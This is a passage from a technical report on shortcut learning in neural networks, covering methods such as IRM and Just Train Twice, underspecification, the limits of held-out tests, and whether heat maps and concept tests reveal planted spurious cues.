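Ordinary training on the pooled data leads the model to use the shortcut, with a weight of about 1.7, because the shortcut is right 85% of the time. At that weight, the derivative in the penalty is −0.087 at the first hospital and +0.087 at the second. Ordinary training adds the two derivatives, so they cancel, but IRM squares them first, which gives a total of 0.015. The shortcut's loss over both hospitals is 0.28 lower than the core feature's, so λ must be at least about 19 for IRM to select the core feature.

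IRM also fails if the shortcut agrees with the label equally often at every hospital, because the shortcut is then as stable as the core feature. If a network memorises all its training data, its losses and their derivatives are near zero for every training hospital, so the penalty is near zero even if the network relies on the shortcut.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has often been no better than careful ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tuned ERM as thoroughly as IRM and other methods for data from several sources, and found ERM hard to beat. Delzer and Bender describe the findings of this study and four later benchmark studies as mixed.

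Newer results are mixed too. Gourabathina and colleagues tested IRM when only one relevant attribute, such as race or age, was known. IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to about 71% on a chest X-ray dataset, and from 48.0% to between 64% and 67% on CivilComments. On a dataset of heart patients, it lowered worst-group accuracy from over 90% to about 50% or less.

### Learning from an earlier network's mistakes

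*Just Train Twice* (JTT) finds the examples that contradict a shortcut by exploiting the fact that the network learns the shortcut first. The developer trains a network briefly, identifies the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. In the logistic regression example, the misclassified examples after one step would have been exactly the minority examples, but after a hundred steps almost no examples would still have been misclassified.

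The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training the first network, and usually picks the point that gives the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The original JTT results, shown in the table, depend on those labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues reran JTT without them, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class, worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. Ordinary training under the same conditions scored 69.1% and 57.6%. JTT's advantage had almost disappeared on Waterbirds and reversed on CelebA, though some of the drop from the original results may come from differences between the two implementations.

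### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data but give different answers elsewhere. For two models and two labels, the loss can be

ℓ(f₁) + ℓ(f₂) − β · average of log[ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ]

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the training data. The average runs over unlabelled examples from a new source, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models give to the first label. If both are 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.18. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the expression is 0.82, and the loss is lower.

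In the stars and moons example, the unlabelled pictures would show objects in new positions. If the first model used location, the second could disagree with it by using size or shape. Someone would then have to label a few of the new pictures to choose between the models, and if the second used size, neither would be the intended one. The method also needs unlabelled pictures in which the cues predict different labels. If every star were still in its usual place, the models could disagree only by making mistakes.

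A related method gives each class several prototypes that must differ from one another. Gourabathina and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy without group labels as 91.0% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA, far above ordinary training. The gains on text were smaller, at 3 points on MultiNLI and 7 on CivilComments.

### When there is more than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real pictures usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens to the other shortcuts when a method suppresses one. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The researchers placed each car in the centre of an urban or country background and added an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right. In the training set, the background matches the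 car in 95% of pictures, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both therefore match in 90.25% of pictures, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on pictures that combined backgrounds and objects in the same proportions as the training data. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

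The researchers then applied group DRO with labels for one cue at a time. With background labels, the drop caused by a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop caused by a misleading object grew to 26.9. With object labels, the object drop shrank to 0.5 points, but the background drop grew to 31.4. Subsampling did even worse, with a background drop of 60.2 points. Last-layer retraining showed a milder version of the same pattern.

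Gradient starvation may explain this, because learning the background had held back the model's learning of the object. After a method balances the backgrounds, the object still matches the car in 95% of pictures and is the next easiest cue to learn.

When both cues were misleading, correcting for one reduced the drop from about 69 points to about 55. Using labels for both cues reduced it to 16.4 points.

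JTT had the same problem without any labels. After one pass through the data, the first network's predictions on balanced pictures matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. Compared with ordinary training, stopping the first network after one pass made the final network more sensitive to the object, while stopping it after two made the final network more sensitive to the background.

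Gourabathina and colleagues proved a general result about the risk of leaving a group out of group DRO. Any division of the data includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. This does not mean that performance drops on every omitted group.

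Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures do. To make a test set called ImageNet-W, the researchers put a similar transparent watermark on every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

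The evidence that suppressing one cue strengthens another is weaker here than in UrbanCars. Training the last layer on repainted pictures to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but this is a difference of only three pictures, since each category has 50 validation pictures. The drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

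The researchers' own method trains a separate last layer for each known cue, using pictures in which they have altered that cue. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles, and the layers' outputs are combined accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method doesn't need cue labels for individual pictures, but someone must list the cues and know how to alter them.

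### A comparison with very few exceptions

Most of these methods appear to work best when the data contain hundreds of exceptions to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared five of them in harder conditions. In most of their nine tests, they trained a network from scratch using 800 training images and 200 validation images. Of these, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The tasks included detecting cancer in tissue from two hospitals with different staining colours, and judging the brightness of a small square on a background whose brightness was the shortcut.

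Two of the methods were group DRO and last-layer retraining. Two others find a direction v in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. One removes that direction from the features, and the other penalises the network for responding to it:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (∇f · v)²

The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, generates the missing exceptions to the shortcut. A generative model alters a picture until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher checks whether the picture's true category has changed too. If only the shortcut cue has changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

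This last method had the highest accuracy, averaged over the four groups, in six of the nine tests. On one version of the squares task, it raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5%, compared with 61.3% for group DRO and 52.1% for last-layer retraining. On one version of the cancer task, it did not raise the score, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why because they could not judge whether the altered tissue looked realistic. Group DRO's gains over ordinary training were smaller, from 0.3 to 17.3 points, but they occurred in every test.

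The comparison favours the winning method in several ways. Bender helped devise it. Its teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it a source of reliable answers that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO only after ordinary training, when the network had often already memorised the exceptions. They also retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, against the advice of the inventors of last-layer retraining.

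More generally, it is hard to choose a final model reliably when the validation set has few images from a minority group. With two such images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model can score well by luck. Methods with many settings to tune suffered most from this.

Group labels were also hard to obtain. The researchers tried to infer them by clustering heat maps of what the network responded to. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. When the cue was gender, they obtained no usable labels.

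### Corrections that do not name the cue

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this dependence. Gourabathina and colleagues train a network on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to see where it fails. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ · (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the right label. The method finds the few directions V in which the features z of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction A that can act only along them:

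new scores = old scores + Aᵀ Vᵀ z

Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, but by only 3.3 points on MultiNLI. It depends on the held-out data containing the relevant failures, and it can treat mislabelled examples as neglected groups. Like last-layer retraining, it cannot add a feature the network never learned.

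Whitening a network's features before fitting the last layer requires even less information. Holstege and colleagues report that whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method helps only if the high-variance features are the misleading ones.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, propose a correction for language models that involves no training. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes indicated each of 16 diseases, and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" at each layer. If this preference grows from an early layer to the last, the method reinforces it. If it stays flat and favours "yes", the method counteracts it. If it switches between "yes" and "no", the method leaves the answer unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones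 wrong.

Gender was irrelevant to all 16 diagnoses, yet changing one gender word altered the answer in up to 53.5% of cases, the figure for hypertension. The correction reduced this to 38.0%, so the model still depended heavily on the word. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they already suspected that the model relied on gender.

Any method that reduces reliance on shortcuts must assume something about the features, because training labels alone may not be enough to identify the intended one, as in the stars and moons example. Li and colleagues cite a proof that such an assumption is necessary. The assumption may be a named cue, a set of environments, or a belief that misleading features are simple.

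A balanced validation set can also help developers select against a shortcut without their noticing. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, as in the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A developer who chooses settings by overall or per-class accuracy on this set is therefore selecting against reliance on the background, even without group labels. A hospital would not have this help if its validation data shared the bias of its training data.

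### Whether large-scale pretraining is enough

Training a network on billions of varied pictures might make these corrections unnecessary. Li and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. A large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet lost 53 points of accuracy on artistic renditions of familiar objects, while a similar one trained by CLIP on captioned web images lost 6. CLIP was also less affected by changes of background, and the watermark raised its carton accuracy by 12 points, compared with 34 for the ImageNet model. Part of CLIP's advantage on renditions may come from the many drawings and paintings in web collections.

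Other pretrained models relied more on some cues. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and then given only a new last layer, lost 10.4 points when the researchers swapped backgrounds, compared with 5.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. When they trained the whole SWAG network further on ImageNet, it lost 4.4 points, so how a developer adapts a pretrained model can matter as much as the pretraining.

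CLIP probably still responds to the watermark because its training images contained it too. Li and colleagues found watermarks in carton pictures from LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. A larger dataset collected from the web can contain the same correlation as a smaller one.

Pretraining on a smaller scale is clearly not enough. Gourabathina and colleagues' networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were all pretrained on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was still below 70%. Language models pretrained on vast amounts of text also still rely on shortcuts, as shown by the answers that changed with a patient's gender and by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's corrupted test items.

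## Why a held-out test cannot certify a model

A developer who has tried several of these corrections still has to decide which model to use, and usually does so by comparing accuracy on a held-out test. Suppose there are two candidates. Model A uses the core feature and is right 95% of the time everywhere. Model B uses a shortcut. It is right 97% of the time when the cue holds and 5% of the time when the cue fails, which happens in 0.5% of the data. B's accuracy on the held-out test is

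0.995 · 97% + 0.005 · 5% ≈ 96.5%

B therefore looks 1.5 points better than A. But in a place where the cue is right only half the time, B's accuracy falls to 51% while A's stays at 95%.

A held-out test of 2,000 examples would contain about ten in which the cue fails. Model A would get nine or ten of them right, and model B probably none or one. But B gets about 40 more of the other 1,990 right, so it finishes about 31 ahead. B scores higher whenever the cue fails in less than about 2.2% of the examples, so a test set a hundred times larger would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Anyone who knew which ten examples to check could easily tell the two models apart, but nobody has marked them.

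Most real models differ less sharply than A and B, so a few exceptions may not be enough to compare them, even when the exceptions are marked. If ten versions of a model guess independently on two exceptions, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, validation scores clearly overestimated test accuracy, and for complex cues the settings with the best validation scores were sometimes the wrong ones.

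### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently in use, their test scores give no reason to choose one over another.

The choice between A and B is a different problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The shortcut carries real information about the label in the training data, so the best possible held-out score requires using it. In their example, a doctor may have drawn surgical ink around a suspicious mole because of something the photograph does not show, so a network that ignores the ink cannot score as well as one that uses it. If A had matched B's 96.5%, the problem would have been underspecification, and the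 developer could have had the better model without losing any held-out accuracy.

A simple model of an epidemic shows how underspecification arises. The number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate, D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, S is the number of people still susceptible and N is the population. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately. The following two invented epidemics look the same at first.

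| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early simulated data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Outside information, such as how long patients remain infectious, would have helped, but more data from the same early period would not.

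### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in deep networks by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out accuracy, then gave them stress tests. If the copies differed much more on a stress test than on the held-out test, and held-out accuracy did not predict which copy would do best on the stress test, the training procedure had left that behaviour to chance.

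They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also started from BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
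| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied positions and settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied in accuracy over twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on any given type of alteration. Large-scale pretraining raised accuracy on every test but did not remove the variation.

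However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. All the copies of ResNet-50 did far worse on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, and they did about as badly as one another on ObjectNet. A failure that all copies share may be structural, or training may produce the same shortcut every time, as it probably would with the stars and moons. Variation between seeds is therefore evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation does not rule it out.

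The medical experiments included a network that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests for creatinine. Most patients have their creatinine measured in a routine set of morning tests, while those who need closer monitoring are also tested at other times. The timing and choice of tests therefore reflect what staff already suspect, and testing habits differ between hospitals.

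Using the records of 703,782 patients, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, with five random seeds for each of three similar designs. On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of cases a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, which lowered the scores and widened the differences between them. In two versions that differed only in their seed, these changes reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly about different patients or times.

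Some of this sensitivity may be justified, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contain medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data.

These results also mean that a stress test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a developer who retrains the same design on the same data with a new seed has to repeat the test.

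### Three kinds of stress test

A *stratified evaluation* divides an ordinary test set into subgroups and compares the model's performance on them. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is one example. D'Amour and colleagues divided test images by skin type to compare ten versions of a network that identifies skin conditions. Accuracy varies more by chance in small subgroups, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Chance could easily explain the differences between versions on type II skin (437 images, p = 0.29), but less easily those on type IV (798 images, p = 0.03).

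Testing each subgroup separately can show which people a model serves badly, but not why, because one group's images may be harder. It also requires labels for the attribute that defines the subgroups and enough examples of each. With only 109 images of type V skin, the researchers could conclude little about that group.

A *shifted evaluation* measures average performance on data from another source, or on data altered in a known way, such as the pixelated pictures. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data had markedly different calibration on the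 new one.

Testing a model on images from a new camera can expose a shortcut the tester did not anticipate, since any cue that stops working with that camera can lower the score. But the score does not identify the cue, and a drop may only mean that the new images are harder. A steady score is weak evidence that the model does not rely on a shortcut if the new images contain the same cue as the old ones.

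A *contrastive evaluation* compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in one respect, like the photographs of moles with and without ink. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, then checked whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor walking closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They repeated this for other professions and correlated the differences in ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although they all did about equally well on the ordinary test.

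Testing a model on matched inputs gives the most direct evidence that it relies on a particular cue. But the tester has to think of the cue and change it without changing anything else. The test also does not measure how often the cue will cause errors when the model is in use.

A model's passing one stress test is little evidence that it will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT on MultiNLI, and all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on its main test. The models' accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, was almost unrelated to their MultiNLI accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.07) and to their results on eleven other stress tests (rank correlations of −0.1 to 0.2).

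### When accuracy rises together

Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large networks, on held-out data and on data from another source (out-of-distribution data). Models with higher held-out accuracy usually had higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. The relationship was close to a straight line after both accuracies were converted with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in converted out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains.

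| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | a new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR10 | pictures of the same categories from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap pictures | new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures | new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

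The line does not mean that accuracy stays the same, only that the drop is predictable. Miller and colleagues explain it with a model in which the examples of each class form a round cloud of points. In the new source, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and both clouds' centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many inputs,

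Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 95% to about 88%, so the second model is still more accurate.

The theorem assumes that the random direction is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. When a shortcut fails, this assumption does not hold, because the data have changed in a feature that the model relies on. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can also fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction.

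They also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect cancer and the out-of-distribution test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out images scored between about 50% and 95% at the new hospital.

The straight lines are compatible with the random-seed experiments because Miller and colleagues compared models whose held-out accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost equal held-out accuracy. A ten-point gain on the held-out test can therefore be a good sign even if a gain of a tenth of a point means nothing.

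### When the relationship breaks

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had missed cases where higher held-out accuracy goes with lower accuracy elsewhere. They retrained the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, using ten seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy on data from a hospital not seen in training. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the models retrained for ten passes, with all ten networks together.

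Held-out accuracy varied little in that experiment, and the pattern became obvious only when the researchers trained extra models to rely on different features. But they also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best held-out scores cannot discover such a trade-off, having discarded the models that would reveal it.

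Memorising wrong labels can also reverse the relationship. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut. With correct labels, accuracy on the held-out test and the other test rose together. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label, networks with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy on the other test. Among networks that did not fit every noisy label, the two accuracies still rose together, though less closely.

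Having half the labels wrong is extreme, but the explanation does not depend on that rate. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details unrelated to the task. Each detail may have little effect on the model's predictions for held-out data, but many of them can change at once in data from a new source. More training data does not necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of label noise it also adds more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In a simulation with a linear model and noisy labels, adding data raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

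The reassurance offered by the straight lines also depends on what the out-of-distribution tests contain. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a change of source reveals reliance on a shortcut, and proved that the positive relationship disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the relationship, which suggests that the shortcuts in those benchmarks do not fail in a harmful way, though it could also mean that harmful failures are uncommon when data change naturally. Either way, a straight line on one benchmark does not show what will happen when a particular cue fails.

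Averages can hide such failures too. Suppose a cue fails in 10% of an out-of-distribution test set, and a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% where the cue holds but lowers it from 40% to 20% where it fails. Overall accuracy still rises from 76% to 83%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. A deliberate search will probably find some such subsets, but the ones they found had recognisable common content and sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

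Labelling new data is expensive, so researchers have also developed methods that estimate a model's accuracy without labels, for example from its confidence or from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when a strong spurious correlation defines the groups in the data, which is when a developer most needs a warning about shortcuts. When the researchers grouped pictures by category instead, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

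### Good scores by accident

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that even a high out-of-distribution score may be an accident. They trained a network on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label perfectly. They then made four test sets in which only one picture, a different one each time, was still tied to the label. The network scored 99.8% on the handwritten-digit set and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the other three. A tester who used only the handwritten-digit set would have concluded that the network was robust to changes in three-quarters of the image.

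A model can also do well because the supposedly new data resemble its training data. CLIP's high accuracy on drawings and paintings may be an example. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP was trained only on natural photographs or only on artistic renditions, its ability to generalise from one kind of picture to the other dropped to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. The original score fairly measured how well CLIP recognises artworks, but not how well it handles kinds of picture it has never seen.

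A classifier that does well at one new hospital may not do well at the next. On Camelyon17, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained sets of classifiers that relied on different features and tested them at two new hospitals. The best classifier at one was usually not the best at the other. A small labelled sample from a hospital was a much better guide to accuracy there. In a few repeated experiments, accuracy on 1% of one hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on that hospital's test set. Such a sample is itself a held-out test, and it remains a good guide only while the hospital's patients, equipment and working practices stay the same.

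## Whether explanations and internal inspection reveal shortcuts

Held-out tests and stress tests evaluate only a model's answers. An auditor with access to the model's internals could instead examine how it reaches them. This might confirm that the model relies on a suspected cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, or reveal one that nobody suspected. Confirming a suspicion is much easier because the auditor already knows which inputs to examine and what to look for.

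### Three kinds of explanation

A *heat map* gives each pixel a number showing how much it mattered to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a label's score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at points on a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals while tracing the score back to the pixels.

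A *concept test* measures how far a label depends on something the auditor names, such as a hospital tag. The auditor collects pictures with and without tags and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart using the network's internal features. The classifier's weights give a direction v in those features that stands for "tag". The label depends on the concept if its score rises when the features move in that direction:

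sensitivity = ∇score · v

A *ranking of influential training examples* estimates how much the loss on one test picture would change if training had given a particular training picture more weight:

influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(training)

Here H describes the curvature of the average training loss. If a network relies on tags, the most influential training pictures for a tagged test picture should also have tags.

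### Networks with planted cues

To test whether these methods reveal shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

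They then checked that each network used its cue. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class. The *spurious score* is the share of these pictures that the network then assigned to that class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The researchers used three measures of how well an explanation method detects a cue. Each compares two explanations.

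| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | For a picture with the cue: the explanation from a network that relies on it, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue | The method can confirm a suspected cue |
| Cause for concern | For a picture without the cue: the explanations from a network that relies on it and from a normal network | Nothing would alert a person who does not know the cue |
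| False alarm | For a picture with the cue: the explanations from the same two networks | The method may blame a cue that the network ignores |

They compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The next table gives the results for bone age with the hospital tag. Its last column compares a normal network's heat map with the ideal one, which highlights only the tag.

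| Heat map | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network and tag-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The heat maps were fairly good at confirming that a network relied on the tag, but they also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For dog pictures, the heat maps' similarity to the tag-only map was 0.71 to 0.88 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 in normal networks. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

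Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps also fail when the cue is unknown, but their cause-for-concern figures support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the two networks' heat maps were only weakly similar on pictures without a tag. However, a difference between heat maps does not identify the tag as the cue, and two normal networks' heat maps might differ as well.

Concept tests confirmed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and they were less prone to false alarms. They did not help detect an unknown cue. When the researchers tested only concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between normal networks and those that relied on a cue.

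Rankings of training pictures worked only if the auditor started from a test picture that contained the cue and noticed that the top-ranked pictures contained it too. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the test picture's class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check can make a defective network look better, because the training pictures with the cue all come from one class.

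They also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed networks using these explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible misleading cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network relying on cue, no warning | Network relying on cue, warning |
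|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw concept tests rejected the defective networks. Without the warning, explanations lowered the median rating of defective networks from 4 to 3, so they raised some doubt but did not lead to rejection. Showing influential training pictures lowered the rating of normal networks just as much. These medians are coarse, and participants who were warned but saw no explanation even rated defective networks above normal ones.

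### Information that people cannot see

An explanation might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to recognise. To test this, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replaced the human judge with a trained classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind. The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

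The networks classified shapes in two collections of computer-generated pictures. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

With three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a defective network almost perfectly from its heat map for a picture that lacked the cue and came from an unrelated class. The researchers could see no obvious sign of the cue in those heat maps.

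Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of noise scored 0.965 for known-cue detection, close to the ideal heat maps' score of 1. The explainer divergence score for the noise was 0.51, correctly showing that it contained no useful information. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two pictures of random noise, so the older measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

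Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people rarely spot an unknown cue in an explanation is compatible with Cardozo and colleagues' finding that the explanation can still contain evidence of it. But Cardozo and colleagues' classifier needed many examples of networks with that same cue, so an auditor who could train one would already know what to look for. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on pictures with an easy cue, and real cues are usually less clear-cut than a planted square.

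A detector can work without knowing the exact cue if its designer knows what form the cue will take. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, assumed that the cue was a single point in a series of measurements. They averaged the gradients over each class and calculated how much of the total fell on one point:

score = largest average gradient / sum of average gradients

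Researchers planted a spike at the start of every training series in one class, in 24 datasets where this clearly harmed the network. A score threshold of 0.15 flagged 19 of the 24 networks and none of those trained on the original data, but the highest score on the original data was 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have raised a false alarm. The test could also miss a cue spread over many points.

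### Clustering heat maps

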